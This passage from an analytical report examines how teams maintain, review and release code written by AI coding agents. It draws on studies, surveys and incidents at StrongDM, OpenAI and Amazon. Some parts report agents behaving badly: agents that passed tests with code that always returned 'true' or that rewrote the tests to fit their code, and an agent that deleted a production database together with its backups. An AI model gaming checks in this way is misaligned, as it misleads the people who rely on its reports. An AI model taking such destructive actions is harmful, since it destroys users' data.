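The second experiment was less favourable to agents. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the bodies of some functions from real projects and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only versions that passed all the existing tests. An agent then attempted a later change, once on the rewritten functions and once on the human-written originals.

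Across four models and four benchmarks, agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons, better in three and equally well in one. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for the model GLM 4.7 on a benchmark of larger professional projects. On average, agents scored about four points lower on bug fixes and eight points lower on refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Each model had one attempt per task, and the smallest benchmark had only 16 tasks, so individual comparisons are unreliable, but the overall pattern is stronger evidence.

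Changes in how the inherited code checked its input or handled errors predicted which tasks would fail, while the usual measures of complexity and length did not. For example, the human-written function might raise an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version continues with an empty one. Both versions pass if no existing test covers a missing value, but a later feature that depends on the error will work only with the human-written version. When a task succeeded with only one of the two versions, such a difference raised the odds that the successful version was the human-written one by a factor of 1.83. These differences explain only part of the gap, and a language model that examined the failures could trace about a fifth of them to this cause.

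Memorisation may explain some of the remaining gap. The tasks come from public projects, so a model's training data may include both the original functions and the later change, which was written to fit them. But that should also have favoured the developers' code in the experiment by Pan and colleagues, where the gap disappeared once the earlier tests passed. Size may be another reason, since the typical change in that experiment was 17 lines in a project of fewer than 2,000, which leaves less room for behaviour that no test covers.

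Together the experiments support a limited version of the reply. Agents can maintain agents' code, and ugly code seems to hinder them less than incorrect code does. They need tests that describe the behaviour later changes will rely on, including what happens when something goes wrong. Neither experiment shows how well people could maintain the same code, which matters whenever an agent gets stuck and a person has to take over.

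### Is rewriting cheap?

Treude warns that, even with agents, recovering what old code did takes more effort than writing new code. That is a problem for a team that plans to let its code decay and replace it every year or two, even if the rewriting itself is easy.

Tangled or duplicated code is harder to replace, as well as harder to change. A team can swap out a tax calculation that is in one module and has its own tests. If agents have written the same calculation into twenty files, the team first has to find each copy and separate it from the surrounding code.

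Being able to rewrite code quickly changes which faults matter. A clumsy function behind a clear boundary, with good tests, is hardly worth arguing about, since an agent can redo it in an afternoon. Decisions that affect the whole system are worth a person's time, such as how the shop stores prices or which parts may call the payment service. Changing those later means changing the data and everything that uses it.

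### What to check before merging

The existing tests are worth checking first, because the evidence for them is strongest. Every test that passed before the change should still pass, and a person should look at any that the agent edited or deleted. It helps to count new failures separately from new successes, because a report that nine more tests pass can omit two that used to pass and now fail. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), another benchmark of agents that keep developing one code base, counts them separately.

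Static analysis is most useful when it compares the code before and after a change, as Liu and colleagues did. Old projects have thousands of warnings that won't be fixed soon, but a team can still reject new ones, and the agent can fix most of those before anyone reviews the code. Some warnings will be wrong. Kashif and colleagues rejected a third of the issues that the tool SonarQube reported, including warnings about names that followed WordPress's official advice. A team should switch off such rules so that agents don't waste time following them.

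The same tools catch long copies but miss short ones. SonarQube usually needs about ten identical statements in a row, so it would probably miss a three-line tax calculation that an agent has written again in different words. An engineer can search the code for "tax" or ask a second agent whether and where the project already does this calculation. The search should also cover places that need the same fix. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that had to make a scheduling library work with a newer version of Python. It replaced the outdated calls only in the function that the task exercised, while the original developer had fixed the whole file.

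The engineer can list the functions that the change made longer and look at any with a complexity score above 10. The agent may have had a good reason to add another branch to a large function, but often that was just the easiest place to put it. A low score isn't the goal in itself, because an agent told to reduce it can cut a function into five pieces that make sense only when read together.

Changes to error handling take a few minutes to find and are easy to overlook in a long diff. The engineer looks for new default values, input checks and code that catches errors, and asks what the program did before in each case. If the new behaviour is right, it needs a test so that the next agent doesn't change it back.

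Code that looks odd needs a comment explaining why it is there. A comment saying that the payment provider rejects requests less than two seconds apart would have kept someone from removing the wait in the checkout code. The agent can write these comments while it still has access to the conversation. A person should check them, because an agent can give a plausible but wrong reason.

A team can run a small version of the experiments above on code that many later changes will build on. It picks a likely next change and has an agent make it in a new session, on a separate copy of the code. For the web shop, that might be adding pounds to the new euro prices. If the agent adds a row of settings and a few tests, the design is probably fine. If it has to edit fourteen files, or the euro prices stop working, the first version has the currency written into too many places. In that case, the team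 discards the trial and has the agent fix the euro code before merging it. The trial isn't worth running for a report that three people will use until Christmas.

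## Reviewing the code: who reads it, and how much of it

Tests, scanners and trial changes can reject a lot of bad code before anyone reads it. A team then has to decide who, if anyone, reads the rest. It has four main options, roughly in order of effort.

- A person reads every line. They can notice mistakes that nobody thought to test for, and at least one person then knows how the code works. The cost grows with the amount of code.
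- A person reads only the risky parts. This keeps most of the benefit if the team can tell which parts are risky.
- Another model reviews the change first. It costs cents and often takes about a minute, but it may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the code.
- Nobody reads the code and tests decide. The team can merge as fast as its agents write, but any mistake the tests miss reaches users.

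### What it costs to read everything

Haynes estimated the cost of the first option using Fable 5.1's September run on Endor Labs' security benchmark. A reviewer would have to read all 156 working patches to find the 67 that were also secure. At half an hour per patch and $100 an hour, the review would cost $7,800, nearly twelve times the run's $672 computing cost.

Haynes's conclusion that better models make review more expensive holds for the total cost, because a better model produces more working patches to read. Opus 5's run produced about 132, which would have cost $6,600 to review. The cost of each secure patch fell slightly, from about $133 with Opus 5 to $126 with Fable 5.1, including reading. The computing portion fell from $19 to $10. A team that reads every patch would save little from cheaper computing and far more if a larger share of the patches were secure.

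The half hour is an assumption, and Endor Labs sells tools that it says will shorten the queue. The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every flaw. The table shows the results if they catch only 70%, an invented figure, and if an automatic filter rejects half the patches before anyone reads them.

| | Patches read | Cost of reading | Secure patches merged | Flawed patches merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
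| Nobody reads | 0 | $0 | 67 | 89 |
| People read all and catch every flaw | 156 | $7,800 | 67 | 0 |
| People read all and catch 70% | 156 | $7,800 | 67 | 27 |
| Filter rejects 78 flawed patches, people catch 70% of the rest | 78 | $3,900 | 67 | 3 |
| Filter rejects 78 patches at random, people catch 70% of the rest | 78 | $3,900 | 34 | 13 |

Reviewers who miss 30% of the flaws cost just as much, but more than a quarter of the patches they approve are flawed. Both filters save $3,900, but the random one also throws away half the secure patches, which somebody has to produce again. A filter that approves half the queue is more dangerous than one that rejects half. If it chose at random, about 45 flawed patches would merge unread, in addition to the 13 that reviewers missed.

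### How well people review

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) provided early evidence that people are overconfident in code they write with AI. In a set of security-related programming tasks, participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant was far weaker than today's models, so the result is limited evidence of how secure generated code is now, though it is still a reason to doubt people's confidence in that code.

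A newer experiment supports this. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are lines of code stating what should be true at some point in a program, such as that a refund is no larger than the payment. Low-quality explanations cut the odds of a correct judgement by 42%, while average confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5. Judging an assertion is a much smaller task than reviewing a pull request, but the result is a warning to reviewers who read the agent's summary and skim the code.

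Reviewers also have more to read. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Among developers who had reviewed code before AI tools arrived, 56% said keeping up was harder now and 22% said it was easier. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools and so has little reason to exaggerate the problems they cause.

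| Problem in review | At least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacked context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code was subtly wrong | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author couldn't explain the change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

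Pull request descriptions have improved, probably because models write them, but more authors can't explain their own changes. A clear description therefore no longer suggests that the author understood the code. One interviewee said that reviewers now have to examine every pull request as if an intern had written it, because a colleague's good record no longer shows how carefully they checked a particular change.

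These are memories and opinions, and only 9% of the people invited responded. But the pattern fits earlier research. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites studies in which workload was among the strongest influences on review quality, and familiarity with the changed code was among the best predictors of finding defects. Agents can increase the workload by adding to the review queue, and can reduce familiarity by letting people change parts of the system they have never worked on.

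There is some evidence that skipping review leads to more maintenance work. In the 182 repositories that Xia and Miller followed, each rise of 10 percentage points in the share of changes merged without review was associated with about 6% more maintenance work on agents' code, relative to human code. This association doesn't establish that skipping review caused the extra work, because projects that skip review may also be careless in other ways. The study also found weak signs that poorer testing went with more maintenance.

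### Making changes easier to review

Developers in Newman and colleagues' survey most often chose self-review as one of the two most helpful remedies. In self-review, the developer who made the change checks it before asking a colleague to, either by reading it or by running an AI reviewer and fixing what it finds. Nearly as many respondents chose giving reviewers more context about the change's intent. Only 18% had seen a team block pull requests above a certain size, but more than half of those ranked it among their top two. Nobody measured whether any of these remedies reduced defects.

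Splitting a large change also helps reviewers read selectively. Suppose an agent adds euro prices to the web shop in a single change of 1,200 lines. The engineer could instead ask for three pull requests, one to store the new prices, one to display them, and one to charge customers in euros. The last has perhaps 150 lines, and a reviewer can give it half an hour of full attention. In the single change, those lines would be scattered among 1,050 others.

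### Reading only the risky parts

Many people who want to change code review favour prioritising it by risk. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), a review of proposals for new ways of working with agents, found that the most commonly named problem was reviewers' limited capacity. Fourteen of the documents it covered supported prioritising by risk.

Reviewers already make such distinctions. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked 239 reviewers how likely they would be to accept various changes without asking for more explanation. All the changes had passed the automated tests.

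| Type of change | Would accept if human-written | Would accept if AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk clean-up | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 80% | 62% |
| Reorganising code without changing what it does | 52% | 20% |
| Improving performance | 23% | 12% |

The real gap is probably smaller than the columns show, because the question about AI code always came second and was worded slightly differently. Still, it makes sense that reorganised code showed the biggest drop. Its author claims that it behaves as before, and tests can confirm this only for the behaviour they cover. Patel and colleagues found that agents did worst on this kind of task when they inherited agent-written code.

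New tests deserve closer review than many reviewers give them. Vercel classes test changes as low-risk, which is reasonable in that a test can't harm a customer directly, but a bad test can let harmful code through for years. Some reviewers in the survey had stopped skimming generated tests and started reading them carefully after finding some that checked nothing useful. Teams should read tests more closely as they read less of the other code.

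A reviewer who reads only selected lines also can't see what is missing, such as the idempotency key in Hall's payment example. Starting with a short list of what the code must contain works better. For the payment endpoint, the list might be a permission check, a limit on the amount, protection against charging twice, and a plan for when the bank doesn't reply. The reviewer then looks for each item, which makes a missing one as obvious as a faulty one.

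### What AI reviewers catch

Two benchmarks from November 2026 test AI reviewers on known mistakes. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha et al., 2026) took bugs that developers had fixed in open-source Python projects and traced each one back to the pull request that introduced it. AI reviewers then examined 174 of those pull requests. The best reviewers found about a third of the known bugs and nearly half of the most severe ones. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found 8%, even though 78% of its comments were useful. A team can therefore be pleased with the comments of a reviewer that misses most of the serious bugs. The best models in the test, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, are about a year old, so current ones probably do better.

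Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested newer models on a different task. They gave three Claude 5.5 models the original request, the whole project and a patch that had passed the usual tests. Each model could run its own tests before accepting or rejecting the patch. Of the 90 patches, 55 were wrong when checked against stricter tests and the official fix.

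| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low effort | 67% | 6% | 4 cents |
| Opus 5.5, high effort | 45% | 6% | 12 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, high effort | 51% | 11% | 0.8 cents |

The effort setting controls how much work the model does before it answers. At low effort, Opus accepted some patches without any reasoning, including six wrong ones. Spending eight cents more to catch another fifth of the wrong patches is an easy decision, but even at high effort the model accepted nearly half of them.

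The table may understate how good these models are. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so accepting some of them may have been right. All the patches came from one project, Django. Shen develops a tool that uses AI reviewers.

If Opus at high effort judged the 156 patches in Haynes's example as it judged the Django ones, it would reject about 49 of the 89 flawed patches and 4 of the 67 secure ones, for $19. People would then read the remaining 103, which would cost $5,150 instead of $7,800. If they caught 70% of the remaining flaws, 12 flawed patches would merge, compared with 27 without the AI review. If nobody read the code afterwards, 40 would merge. These estimates may not hold, because the Django mistakes were not mainly security flaws, and flaws that a model misses may also be harder for people to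 spot. Even so, AI review looks useful for screening patches before people read them, but poor as the final check.

Catching more problems usually means raising more false alarms. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) presents a review tool of that name and compares it with Claude Code. With some models, Claude Code found 23% to 29% of the known issues, but only 7% or 8% of its comments matched a known issue. OpenCodeReview found 12% to 20% of the issues, and 25% to 38% of its comments matched one. Some unmatched comments may have identified other real problems, but if nearly all of them were wrong, a person would have to read about 13 of Claude Code's comments to find one real problem, and would probably soon stop reading them.

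AI reviewers also struggle to find bugs when the code doesn't show what it should do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments in which models reviewed functions with one planted bug each. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how much the bug depended on specialist knowledge. One function used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between known values. In all five runs of one experiment, the reviewer questioned how the data was sorted instead and declared the method correct. A written specification can give the reviewer the missing rule to check the code against.

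Field studies are less clear. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) found that projects merged 45% of agents' pull requests when only AI tools had commented, and 68% when only people had. The AI tools' comments were often unimportant. But perhaps nobody at the project cared about the pull requests that no person commented on, in which case better AI comments would not have got them merged.

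In Newman and colleagues' survey, 82% of developers had used AI for code review. Most said it made their reviews better and faster, but those who used it found it no easier to keep up with reviews than those who didn't. The most likely explanation is that developers with the longest review queues turn to AI first. More than half said AI comments missed important problems at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that relying on AI had made their own review inadequate.

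### How professionals say they work

In late 2025, Huang, Reyna and colleagues, a mostly university-based team, watched 13 experienced developers use agents and surveyed another 99 for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*. They report that the developers planned the work themselves, gave agents only a few steps at a time, and checked the results. Survey respondents said they had to modify the agent's code about half the time, and none thought agents were suitable for working entirely on their own.

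Not all of the 13 observed developers read the code, however. Nine were working on familiar kinds of task and carefully reviewed every change, and one wrote his own code. The other three were working outside their expertise. They watched the agent's decisions and tried out the program, but didn't necessarily read the code, which is understandable because reading unfamiliar code is slow and less likely to reveal anything. As a result, the code that most needs expert review may be the least likely to get it, though these developers could have asked a colleague who knew the area to review it.

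The study's title is therefore a little too strong. The researchers recruited survey respondents from AI-related projects on GitHub and watched the other participants for only 45 minutes each, and people may be more careful than usual while being watched. The evidence is also ageing, because agents have since improved a lot. In Newman and colleagues' 2026 survey, 71% of respondents said their reviews had shifted away from details and towards design and intent. One interviewee described suddenly losing the patience to read code line by line.

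Surveys sponsored by companies with something to sell need more caution. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes one by the research firm Coleman Parkes, which found that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. The finding is plausible and agrees with independent work, but the sponsor, Undo, sells software for finding the causes of bugs and would benefit if customers believed it.

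Some open-source projects have begun to adopt written policies on AI contributions. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, which found that 118 had one. Most of these policies allowed AI assistance, and 74% required human involvement. Open-source projects face a particular problem because strangers can now send them large changes that took almost no effort to produce.

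### Can anyone own code they haven't read?

Ewerlöf argues that people can't be responsible for code they don't understand. Nobody can punish a model, so a person has to answer for the software, and that person needs to know how it behaves to repair it when the agent can't. He says the time spent understanding code should depend on how much risk the business can tolerate, which is little in fields such as healthcare, finance and aviation.

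The opposite view is that specifications, tests and monitoring can replace reading the code. StrongDM's AI team, which built software for managing users' permissions across connected services, holds a strong version of this view. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) gives the team's rules, which forbid people to write or review code.

The team soon found that ordinary tests weren't enough. An agent could pass a narrow test with code that always returned "true", or rewrite the test to match its code. So the team wrote scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often kept them outside the code base. A model then judges the share of runs in which the software would probably have satisfied the user. The agents also built working imitations of Slack, Jira, Google Drive and other services, so the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour and test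 failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services.

This is a serious answer to the problem of agents writing their own tests, but it depends on people thinking of the right scenarios and on a model judging the results correctly. The imitations are also a weak point, because a scenario can pass against a copy of Slack that behaves differently from the real one.

McCarthy gives no figures for defects, outages or security flaws, so outsiders can't tell how well the method works. In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) describes seeing working demonstrations when he visited the team in October 2025. The imitated services impressed him, but he thought security software was the last thing you would expect anyone to build from unreviewed code.

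He was also put off by the price. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on computing for each engineer, or about $20,000 a month. At Haynes's rates, $1,000 would pay a person to read 20 patches. The comparison isn't quite fair, since StrongDM's money also pays for writing the code, but it shows that replacing reading with heavy testing doesn't necessarily save money.

OpenAI's more detailed account, *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), describes a product that the company's Codex agent wrote from scratch, with no code written by hand. In five months, a team that grew from three engineers to seven merged about 1,500 pull requests, producing around a million lines, including tests and documentation. People may review changes but don't have to. Agents review one another's work, and they can run the product, read its logs and record videos of a bug before and after fixing it.

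The engineers stopped reading the code because there was too much of it. Each of them merged an average of 3.5 pull requests a day, and a million lines over 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines per pull request. If an engineer can read 175 lines, the average length of a solution in SusVibes, in half an hour, reading everything would have taken each of them almost seven hours a day.

Not reading the code didn't free all of that time. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code, because the agent copied bad patterns it found in the project. They later turned their preferences into rules that tools could enforce, such as which parts of the program may depend on which others, and had agents regularly check for violations. *Harness Engineering*, a response on Martin Fowler's website, sensibly concludes from this that such systems should direct people's attention to where it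 matters most rather than try to eliminate it.

OpenAI sells Codex, and Lopopolo gives no defect rates either. The product was an internal trial version used by hundreds of people at the company and some outside testers, so mistakes were easy to correct. Lopopolo writes that the team doesn't yet know how the design will hold up over years, and warns others not to expect the same results without a similar investment. Two months earlier, Nicholson's *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* (2025) described OpenAI engineers as fully accountable for every line they ship. Both accounts can be true, because people can be accountable for code they haven't read, though Ewerlöf argues that they shouldn't be.

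The two companies have shown that small, skilled teams can build large programs without reading the code and maintain them for several months, but not how often those programs fail or whether they would fail less if someone read the code. Newman and colleagues' survey supports Ewerlöf's worry that people no longer understand what they submit, but it doesn't measure how this affects the software. Pan and colleagues' experiment even suggests that agents can maintain their own code without human help, as long as it passes every earlier test. To settle the dispute, a company would have to randomly choose which of a set of similar changes get read, keep the tests the same, and count the failures over a year or more. None of these sources reports such an experiment.

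The two sides are closer on high-risk code than their slogans suggest. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace people as reviewers, but it recommends keeping human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code. Ewerlöf, in turn, accepts unread code in prototypes and personal tools. StrongDM is the exception, since it applies its rule to security software. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that existing regulation isn't prepared for this.

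Most of the remaining disagreement is about ordinary business software, where it helps to distinguish understanding the system from reading its code. An engineer who wrote the specification for a web shop, chose its failure tests and can trace a wrong price through its logs may understand it better than a colleague who skimmed 2,000 lines of its code. Before merging, a team can test the understanding of the engineer in charge by asking what happens if the payment provider times out halfway through an order, and how they would find and undo the damage without the agent's help. If the engineer can't answer, someone should read that part of the code.

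## Releasing the code and answering for it

Some faults get past both testing and review, and someone has to answer for the damage they do. The damage depends on how many users encounter a fault before the team notices it and how quickly the team can undo it.

### Releasing in small steps

Releases are safer when they are small. A team that deploys one pull request at a time knows where to look if errors rise. If it deploys 40 together, it has to find the faulty one among them, and going back to the previous version also withdraws the 39 good ones.

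The team then releases the change to a few users, often 1%, and monitors it. Hall suggests tracking the error rate, how long users wait for a reply and how close the machines are to their limits. If the figures look normal, the team expands the release to perhaps 10% of users, then 50%, then everyone. If they don't, the team turns the change off with a feature flag, which takes seconds, or rolls back to the previous version, which usually takes minutes.

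Flags need tests too. An agent might write a flag that, when turned off, hides the euro prices on the page but leaves the new code calculating the basket. The tests should run once with the flag on and once with it off.

Coding agents have given teams far more releases to manage. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) reports that Vercel's platform handled about six million deployments a day by June 2026. Agents triggered more than half of them, up from under 3% six months earlier, although many were previews that no customer sees. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the number of changes Spotify merged each month more than doubled. The company responded by changing its testing, monitoring and capacity for rollbacks. In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, Singer, who runs technology at Spotify, blames the strain on reliability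 on the pace of change, not sloppy AI code. Singer may be inclined to defend the company's code, but more changes would produce more failures to undo even if the failure rate stayed the same.

### A faulty change at 1% of traffic

Suppose an agent speeds up the web shop's checkout by removing the unexplained wait between payment requests. The payment provider now rejects some of the requests, but the tests pass because they use a fake payment service that accepts requests at any speed. The fault affects only the customers who split a payment between a gift card and a bank card, about one in ten of all customers.

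The shop gets 12,000 checkout attempts an hour, and 2% of them normally fail, mostly because banks decline the cards. (All these figures are invented.) The team releases the change to 1% of customers, who make 120 attempts an hour. Normally two or three of those would fail, but the fault raises that to about 14. An alarm goes off if eight or more fail in the first hour. Chance alone would set it off in about one release in 300, while this fault sets it off 97% of the time.

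The table compares this with releasing the change to everyone at once. It counts only the failures that the fault adds.

| | Released to 1% | Released to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time until the alarm | 34 minutes | 1 minute |
| Extra failed checkouts by then | 7 | 20 |
| Total if an engineer turns it off 10 minutes later | 9 | 216 |
| Total if an engineer turns it off an hour later | 18 | about 1,200 |

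The fault takes longer to show up in the 1% release, because a few failures have to accumulate before they stand out from the normal ones. Once it shows up, each minute of delay does a hundredth of the harm it would in a full release. A team that starts with 1% therefore doesn't need somebody watching the screen the whole time, as it would if it released to everyone at once.

For the comparison to be reliable, the team should keep each customer on one version. Someone whose payment fails may try again, and if the second attempt runs on the old version, it succeeds and hides the problem. The team should also compare the two versions over the same hour. If a bank has an outage, failures rise in both groups, and the new code probably didn't cause them.

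A rarer fault could easily go undetected. If it affected one checkout in 10,000, it would occur in the 1% group about once every three and a half days, among about 200 ordinary failures. For the most expensive mistakes, the team can instead track a count that should always be zero, such as orders that the provider charged twice, and stop the release after a single case.

Monitoring error rates also won't catch code that runs without errors but does the wrong thing. The agent that converted dollar prices instead of using the sales team's euro prices would cause no failed checkouts, and sales might even go up because the shirts would be too cheap. Somebody has to compare the prices charged with the intended ones to find the mistake.

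Some companies go further and release features as experiments, comparing what customers do with and without them. Spotify, which sells the tool that runs the experiments, reports in *When AI writes the code, who decides what ships?* that 42% of them end in a rollback. That figure isn't a defect rate, because it probably includes many features that worked as planned but didn't help.

### What a rollback can't undo

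Rolling back restores the old code but doesn't undo changes to the data. Suppose the new version of the shop records a €19.99 order as "19.99" and puts the currency in a new column. The old version doesn't read that column, so after a rollback it would treat the order as $19.99 and refund the wrong amount.

Teams usually solve this by splitting the change into several releases. The first adds the column and the code to read it, but doesn't offer euros yet. The second starts taking euro orders. If the second release goes wrong, the team returns to the first, which can read every order already placed. To test this beforehand, the team can place some euro orders on a copy of the system, roll back, and try to refund them. Hall recommends this kind of rehearsal, plus a separate authorisation step, for any deployment that changes stored data.

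Backups help only if the same fault can't destroy them. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, describes an agent that deleted a start-up's production database in April 2026, along with every backup of the disks it was on. The deletion took one command and nine seconds. The login that can delete the data should therefore be unable to change or delete the backups.

Configuration changes need the same caution as code changes. According to paddo, changes to configuration, data and automation, rather than pull requests, triggered the worst outages of the year to September 2026. A team that releases code to 1% of users first but sends a new setting to every server at once is still exposed to the more dangerous kind of change.

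Rollback is also little use against an old fault. In July 2026 Microsoft released a fix for the gateway servers that handle traffic for Microsoft 365, its online office software. The fix contained a bug that made servers freeze under certain loads, which did not occur until 12 November, more than three months later. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes three conditions that coincided that day, none of which would normally have caused trouble. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of available servers, traffic from Teams had moved onto the gateways used for email, and North American demand reached its daily peak.

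When the first servers froze, the system sent their traffic to the others and overloaded them too. Within two hours more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding, according to Woodruff, and the outage lasted almost 24 hours. Restarting them didn't help at first because the waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed each server that came back, as ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026) reports.

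A release to 1% of users in July would probably have gone without problems, because the dangerous combination didn't exist yet. The better protection is to test under more load than the system has ever had, with some servers switched off, and to have a way to let users back in gradually.

### Surveys of outages

The most quoted evidence on failures in operation comes from a survey sponsored by Undo, which sells debugging software. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the survey covered 300 senior engineering leaders in July and August 2026, all at large US or British companies that develop critical software on complex code bases. Of these, 81% said their organisation had had a production incident or outage "linked to" its use of AI coding tools in the previous six months.

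The leaders judged for themselves what counted as linked. That could include a fault in generated code, a wrong diagnosis by a chatbot, or an ordinary bug in a change where someone had used code completion. The question therefore doesn't support the headline claim that AI code caused the outages.

The figure is also weak evidence about whether AI-generated code is worse than human code. Suppose AI tools help with 40% of a company's changes, and those changes are as risky as the rest. If the company has three incidents in six months, there is a 78% chance that at least one involved an AI-assisted change. With four incidents, the chance is 87%. We would therefore expect a result around 81% from large companies even if AI made no difference.

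Other vendors' surveys had conflicting results. Most leaders surveyed for New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026) reported more incidents, while Aikido's *State of AI in Security & Development* (2026) found serious incidents at far fewer companies.

| Sponsor | What it sells | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | Debugging tools | 300 engineering leaders | 81% had an incident linked to AI tools |
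| New Relic | Monitoring tools | 200 engineering leaders | 78% had more incidents |
| Aikido | Security tools | 450 security leaders, developers and security engineers | 20% had a serious incident linked to AI code |

Aikido's figure is a quarter of Undo's. The word "serious" probably explains some of the gap, and the respondents had different jobs. The sponsors' interests don't explain it, because all three profit if buyers worry about AI-generated code. A figure that changes this much with the wording is no basis for a decision about a particular system.

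Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, analysed about two years of company records on 22,000 developers for its *AI Engineering Report 2026*. As AI use grew, incidents per merged pull request rose by 242.7%, and the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%.

This is more worrying than the surveys, but it has the same gap. Ardan Labs' *AI-Generated Code Quality* (2026) points out that the data doesn't link each incident to the change that caused it, so the typical pull request hasn't necessarily become three times as dangerous. Bugs per developer rose by only 54%. Part of the increase in incidents may come from what companies chose to record, or from other changes at companies that were adopting AI quickly.

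### AI use and delivery stability

DORA, a research programme at Google, has surveyed software teams for more than a decade, which makes it a steadier source than a vendor's one-off poll. It defines "stability" as how rarely a deployment fails and needs urgent repair, or leads to an unplanned release to fix a bug. "Throughput" is roughly how quickly and how often a team delivers changes.

In DORA's 2024 results, as Encore (2026) summarises them, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% drop in throughput and a 7.2% drop in stability. In the next survey, run in June and July 2025 for Google's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), AI use was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, describes this as faster delivery "often at the cost of stability".

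More frequent deployment doesn't by itself explain the drop in stability, because stability concerns the share of deployments that go wrong. Larger changes are a likelier cause. DORA's researchers suspected this in 2024, because people who can generate code quickly tend to put more of it into each change. *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there* (Sev, 2026) lists working in small batches and reliable rollback among the protections in the 2025 report. Harvey gave TechTarget a simpler explanation, that teams under pressure always improve speed before stability.

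These are correlations between people's answers, and struggling teams may adopt AI to catch up. But they agree with the studies of merged code, in which agents' changes needed fixing more often than human ones. Both sets of results date from 2025 or earlier. DORA published another report in May 2026, on the financial return from AI. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) mentions that productivity dips for the first one to three months before output climbs, but this concerns speed rather than failures.

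### Amazon's disputed incidents

Amazon's incidents show why it is also difficult to learn from single outages, even though investigators can follow the cause of each one step by step.

In December 2025, customers in one of the 39 regions of AWS, Amazon's cloud service, briefly lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking their spending. The Financial Times linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding tool. Amazon replied that the cause was a role with the wrong permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a person typing commands. It called the event extremely limited, but still began requiring peer review for access to production.

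Both accounts could be true. If an agent does damage with permissions that a person set too broadly, the agent and the permissions both contributed, as in the Replit deletion. Amazon's remedy makes sense whichever is to blame. The two sides also disagreed about a second incident. According to GeekWire, an AWS spokesperson eventually said that it had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

The argument resumed in March 2026, after four high-severity incidents on Amazon's shopping site in one week. The longest kept customers from paying or seeing prices for about six hours. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes an internal briefing note, seen by the Financial Times, that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts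 humans further back in the loop*, reports that somebody deleted the note's reference to AI before the meeting it was written for.

In a second rebuttal, Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and none had involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems had let the mistake spread further than they should have. Amazon classes the cause as user error, "unrelated to AI". Others could fairly call the outage AI-related because it began with bad advice from an AI tool, and a respondent to Undo's survey might well have counted it.

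Public sources don't establish what approvals Amazon then required. According to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the shopping site's infrastructure, wrote in a note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. CNBC reported that he also promised "controlled friction" for deployments to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. The note may have described a plan that the company dropped, or a rule for one department. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, was unimpressed by the rebuttals and thought the company had moved from "informing" to "coping".

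Requiring senior approval for every AI-assisted change leaves senior engineers less time for dangerous changes when most changes are AI-assisted. Their time is better spent on extra review of high-risk code, such as the checkout, whoever wrote it.

### Outages without AI-written code

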